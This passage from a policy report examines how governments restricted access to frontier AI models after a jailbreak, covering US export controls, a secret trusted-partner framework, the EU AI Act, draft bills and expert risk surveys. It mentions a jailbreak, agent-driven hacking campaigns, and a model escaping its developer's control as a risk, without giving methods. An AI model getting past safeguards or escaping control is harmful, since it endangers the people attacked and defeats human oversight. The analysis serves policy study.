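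Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that his letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

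### Nationality as a test of trust

Nationality is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. If the jailbreak was dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. The rule also cut off a hospital's security team in Britain. It makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, but a capable service could probably borrow or steal an American account.

The government then restored access to Mythos 5 before Fable, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos from June 26, while the public waited until July for Fable. This order is defensible under the logic of access programs, but it left out foreign defenders. When Fable returned, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its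 partners abroad.

Identity checks would have made the June order less disruptive, since Anthropic could have cut off foreigners and left Americans connected. They would also make such orders easier to issue. The shutdown angered American companies and security experts, which may have helped end it. A government that could cut off only foreigners might face much less pressure to relent.

Agents make a rule based on nationality harder to follow. Another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that a foreign employee might use a restricted model indirectly, through a company tool or an autonomous agent that sends requests to it. A passport check at login would miss this, so in a multi-agent system the company would have to record which person each agent was working for and pass that information on whenever one agent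 started another.

### What customers did meanwhile

There is little evidence of how customers coped. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that called the two models, reroute it, and check whether any of their software switched automatically to Anthropic's latest release. The Next Web mentions paying customers going elsewhere but gives no figures.

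Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. This makes the recall a weak test of dependence on one provider, and withdrawing a model that companies had built on for a year would probably do far more damage. Anthropic could help measure this dependence by publishing how many Fable customers moved to Opus and how many had left by July. Data from companies that host several firms' models could show whether customers went to American rivals or to open models.

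Lawyers at Spencer Fane saw a gap in customers' contracts, because a suspension of 18 days was much longer than the outages that providers normally compensate but perhaps too short to justify ending a contract. They suggested that customers ask suppliers to show they could switch to another model. Switching is probably harder for a group of agents than for a chatbot, because the orchestrator's instructions and the checks on each agent's work may suit one model better than another.

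The recall may have strengthened the case for open weights abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the recall showed allies they could lose a leading model overnight, and predicts that other countries will rely more on open models and on their own. If they do, a measure meant to keep a capability from foreigners will have pushed them towards models that no government can withdraw. The paper cites projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, but Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, four months before the recall, so such projects are evidence of an existing trend and not of the recall's effect.

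### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department issued its order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. What counts as the technology here is less clear. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

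- **The weights.** These fit the law best, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.
- **Dangerous answers.** Code for attacking a computer might count as controlled information. A ban on all foreign use would then be justified only if the safeguards let too many such answers through.
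- **Any use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order, but export controls have traditionally not covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the order was lawful. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few named countries but applied it to nearly every foreigner. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, so even a successful lawsuit would probably not have restored access sooner.

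The export rules also exempt software that its maker has published widely. An open-weights model would therefore probably be exempt, even if it could do everything the restricted model could.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers instead of releasing it to everyone. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the administration had approved each customer. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, and said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The government agreed to a broad launch on July 8.

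OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls made the voluntary framework compulsory in practice. The center is a critic of the administration, but people close to the president were also worried. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned that limiting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's AI strategy.

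In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their cybersecurity programs' partner lists. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. By October, Anthropic's rules had the company and the government jointly review applicants for its least restricted tier, so at least part of CNBC's report proved right.

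The administration finished its framework in early August and showed it to selected companies but not to the public. Sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) said it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but did not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, a developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model and log who used it. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner and whether foreign governments would be eligible.

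The confusion lasted at least until October. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies eager to join a program that nobody outside the administration seemed to understand. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still found no public criteria for trusted partners.

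Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other party. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would have no list of approved users to check. Favouritism toward large companies is more likely, because they already know the officials. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) notes that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A small security firm that applies to Anthropic can read the requirements and reapply after seven days, but a firm that the government leaves out may never learn why, and the June order gives it no right to sue.

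The NSA currently both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so an error could easily go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would keep the test secret. The government's standards institute would publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and research centres that take no money from AI developers would check the NSA's assessments. Neither change would let a rejected firm appeal, but it could use the published criteria to argue its case.

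### The European Union's powers

The European Union can also remove a model from its market, but under a published law. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained in August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

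RUSI contrasts the Act's published legal basis with the American order's classified threshold. Under the Act, a provider can respond before the Commission decides, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. These rights protect providers better than the Lutnick letter does. Customers are less protected than providers, since a European business that depends on a model could still lose it while the provider and the Commission argue.

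The Act applies to open models too. It exempts them from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", which roughly means they are among the most capable models and could cause harm on a large scale. The Commission could therefore order a Chinese developer to stop offering such a model in Europe, though it could not erase copies people had already downloaded.

The EU AI Act does not limit how many agents a customer may run, but it lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can use among the factors for judging systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat a model built to direct hundreds of subagents as more dangerous than one that only answers questions. A free agent framework with no model of its own is not a general-purpose model, so these powers don't apply to it.

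### Bills on blocking a release

The argument in Congress is about how much proof the government should need before it can block a model. Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington would then decide whether the government could block the model, according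 to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The Fable jailbreak would almost certainly have failed this test, since eight other models could do the same. Real attacks such as the Cairn operator's might fail it too. The operator broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, whose losses would have had to average about $10 million each to total $1 billion. Some reported hardly any harm. Under the draft, the government might have to tolerate a model that made many such campaigns possible, because no single campaign was a catastrophe.

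The draft angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thinks the draft might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is plausible, because the June directive required no judge and no proof of imminent deaths. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

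A high standard of proof protects companies from a repeat of June, but a court hearing takes time. An attacker's agents can break into a network in less than a day, so they could do a lot of damage before the hearing ended. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review, and would perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. If the restriction expired after a week or two unless a judge renewed it, the government could act immediately but would still have to prove its case.

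### What each power reaches

| Power | Open weights | Agent frameworks | Number of agents | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2 and August framework | Excluded | No | No | None provided |
| US export controls, as used on June 12 | Probably exempt once published | No | No | None provided; companies can sue |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but not copies already downloaded | No, unless combined with a model | No | Yes, in the EU's courts |
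| Anthropic's draft bill | Perhaps, before publication | Not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms | A judge decides before any block |

The exemption for open models made more sense in August than it does now. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption that month and noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Three months later, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly equals Mythos 5 and which anyone with the hardware can download. The US government had barred all foreigners from using Mythos 5 in June.

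Ending the exemption would not solve this, because Moonshot is in Beijing and has no reason to submit its models to the NSA. Pressuring the American companies that host Kimi or rent out chips would inconvenience attackers who depend on those companies, but also defenders who use Kimi to check their own code.

So far, the only response governments have had to dangerous agents is to withdraw the model they run on. This stops every agent using that provider's copy, whether a criminal or a hospital runs it. A government worried about mass attacks could instead ask the provider to cap how many agents each unverified customer can run while the government investigates. In June, a cap would have slowed anyone trying to use the Amazon jailbreak against thousands of targets, while letting nearly everyone else keep using Fable 5.

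## Expert surveys, forecasts and public opinion

No experiment can settle the argument about access, because we can't both publish and restrict the same powerful model and compare the harm. Governments have to decide anyway, and they can ask people who study the risks. In one survey, 272 experts rated misuse of AI and concentration of power about equally likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. A smaller study of epidemics supports restrictions more clearly, at least in biology.

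### How the survey worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The team invited 826 people, found through conferences, publications, referrals and nominations by other participants, and 163 of them took part. The rest of the panel volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Everyone needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America.

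The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. From a list of 24 risks, the experts rated the ones they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that these bodies would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Every expert also picked up to three of the 24 as their greatest concerns.

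### Misuse, concentrated power and multi-agent risks

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization | Multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with knowledge of the field | 84 | 80 | 109 |
| Average severity (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.47 | 3.44 at most |
| Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 21% | 18% | Over 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures | 12% | 11% | 5–10% |
| Share of all experts naming it a top concern | 26.8% | 23.5% | 21.6% at most |

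The inferred limits for multi-agent risks come from the results that Saeri and colleagues report for the whole list. For example, only five risks stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures, and multi-agent risks were not among them, so their figure was at most 10%.

The chance of catastrophe is more useful than the severity score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines the score as an average of the five levels, weighted by their probabilities. A risk certain to cause "severe" harm would score 4, and so would one with a 75% chance of catastrophe and a 25% chance of negligible harm, though most people would fear the second far more.

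The estimated chance of catastrophe was slightly higher for weapons and cyberattacks (95% interval 15–27%) than for power centralization (12–25%), but the intervals overlap so much that the difference means little. The survey therefore offers little support for either side of the access debate. A policy that cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by a tenth and raised the risk from power centralization by a tenth would leave their sum almost unchanged.

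Both categories are also much broader than the question of access. The first includes governments that build autonomous weapons, which identity checks on customers would not stop. The second includes growing inequality, which could worry someone who has no objection to access programs.

Saeri and colleagues used "multi-agent risks" for harm that arises when agents interact, such as collusion or one failure setting off others. A criminal who directs 44 agents against Japanese companies would belong under weapons and cyberattacks, so the lower rating for multi-agent risks is not evidence that coordination adds little to misuse. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. Another worried less about a single very capable system than about many that work together faster than people can follow.

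### How far the experts disagreed

The intervals describe uncertainty about the average answer, and individual answers varied far more. With about 80 experts, intervals this wide imply a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points. If a third of the experts said 60% and the rest said zero, for example, the spread would be in this range and the average would be 20%, even though no expert gave that answer.

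Saeri and colleagues report that the experts mostly agreed on the typical level of harm but differed sharply over catastrophe. They also report more disagreement about risks with little historical precedent, such as power centralization, although the intervals for the two risks in the table are about equally wide.

Some of the disagreement may come from how experts read the question. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, experts had to say how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over five years. One participant wrote that attacks involving AI already did more damage than the catastrophic level of "$20b per year", or $100 billion over five years. This person had apparently added up the losses from ordinary crime, while others may have imagined a single disaster. The 21% figure looks low if it covers total losses, but alarmingly high if it refers to a single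 disaster.

The experts also had different measures in mind. One thought the pragmatic answer to cyberattacks was for all sides to have the capability, so that attack and defence would balance. Another, commenting on dangerous capabilities, listed controls on computing power and compulsory testing before release. The first answer resembles the case for wide access and the second the case for restriction, yet the survey put both under "pragmatic" measures. The team deliberately kept the description short and accepts that people imagined different policies. The fall from 21% to 12% suggests that experts think some measures would help, but it doesn't show which ones a government should adopt.

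The experts agreed more about who should act. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and regulators, and much less to users. This fits hosted models better than open-weight models, which developers have little control over after release. The experts also gave comparatively little responsibility to companies that supply computing power or data, although companies that rent out chips could still turn away someone running an open model. Saeri and colleagues think that how much responsibility these suppliers have for multi-agent risks is mainly a question of values, which more data would not answer.

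### An epidemic with and without safeguards

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked them about specific safeguards and the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated that chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

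The experts then considered two measures, one requiring the most advanced models to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, and the other requiring DNA companies in the major economies to screen their customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that both measures together brought the estimated risk back close to the baseline, whether AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza.

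If the annual risk without safeguards is 1.5%, returning it to 0.3% would cut it by 80%. If "close to baseline" meant 0.4%, the cut would be 73%, and the measures would still remove more than nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. Since the epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, an extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Preventing those deaths would justify considerable inconvenience for people who order DNA.

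The result's implications for open weights are less clear, because the combined estimate does not separate the reduction due to closing the models from the reduction due to screening the orders. The split matters because a ban on open weights would affect everyone who uses open models, while screening inconveniences a small number of laboratories and works whichever model a customer has used. If screening accounted for most of the reduction, the study would support controls on DNA much more than controls on AI.

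Both measures would also be hard to put in place, because American rules don't bind Moonshot and much DNA screening is still voluntary. The low estimate therefore depends on rules that governments have largely not made.

A median can also hide strong disagreement. Up to 22 of the 46 experts could have given far higher answers, even 50%, without changing it. Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. This is one reason the two studies look so different. A risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years, a third of the 21% they found for weapons and cyberattacks, even though their death threshold for a catastrophe was ten times as high. However, their category also covered cyberattacks, and $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe even without any deaths.

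### Forecasts about hacking

The same method would suit forecasts of hacking. Forecasts of when open models will catch up with closed ones don't estimate how much damage would follow. It would be more useful to ask forecasters how many organisations AI agents will break into in 2027 if someone publishes an open model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by June, and how many if nobody does. The difference between the two answers would be an estimate of the marginal risk of publishing it.

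Only one of the two answers, the one about whether the model comes out by June, could ever be checked. Forecasters could still earn some trust by doing well on questions with known outcomes. They could also give separate estimates for operators limited to ten agents and for those with no limit. Neither the survey nor the epidemic study compared such limits, so they provide little evidence on whether capping the number of agents would help.

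### Why many experts can share one mistake

When no trial is possible, expert judgment can combine evidence that no single experiment covers. It can also show what people disagree about. The participant who wanted all sides to have hacking tools and the one who wanted controls on computing power could each say what evidence would change their mind, and researchers could then look for it.

However, a large panel is less informative than it looks if its members have read the same papers and worry about the same scenarios. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, then n experts are worth this many independent ones:

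n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks would provide about as much information as five independent experts, and so would a thousand. The real correlation is unknown, but the survey's intervals don't account for shared errors. Showing participants each other's answers can correct misunderstandings, but it can also spread a persuasive mistake.

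The sample could also push the estimates up. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore the invitation, and experts rated only the risks in their own fields, which they may take especially seriously. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give much higher probabilities of extreme events than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they counted only a disaster that kills 800 million people, so the gap is partly due to different definitions. The question about top concerns partly checks for bias from experts rating only their own fields, because it let all of them choose from the full list of risks. Weapons and cyberattacks still came first, with power centralization second.

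The survey is also out of date. Its last round ended five months before Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first partners and a year before an open model matched it. The experts' first scenario assumed no new safeguards, but since then OpenAI and Anthropic have set up access programs and the American government has briefly barred foreigners from two models. It is hard to say whether 21% is now too high or too low. Asking the same experts the same questions again would show how much a year of attacks and restrictions had changed their estimates.

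The epidemic forecast is easier to update because it depends on a testable condition. If current models match the team of virologists, the estimate to use for 2028 is 1.5%, unless governments adopt the safeguards.

### What to ask the public

Many people are worried about AI, but a poll that measures only worry is a poor guide to access policy. The same person can fear both criminals with powerful agents and the companies that would keep those agents to themselves.

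Public opinion is also weak evidence about facts, such as whether an identity check would stop an attacker, but it is much better evidence about values. Security experts have no special authority on whether it is acceptable to turn away hundreds of honest users to prevent one break-in.

Answers to poll questions about identity checks would probably depend heavily on the wording. "Should AI companies check who uses their most powerful models?" is easy to agree with because it suggests a benefit and mentions no drawback. "Should you have to show a photo ID before you can use an AI model?" may get a very different response from the same people. A fair question would describe the check, specify who would have to take it, and include both the harm it might prevent and the number of honest people it might exclude. Pollsters could ask half of the respondents about checking everyone and the other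 half about checking only people who want to run thousands of agents. Comparing the two groups would show whether people object to identity checks in general or only to checks on ordinary users.
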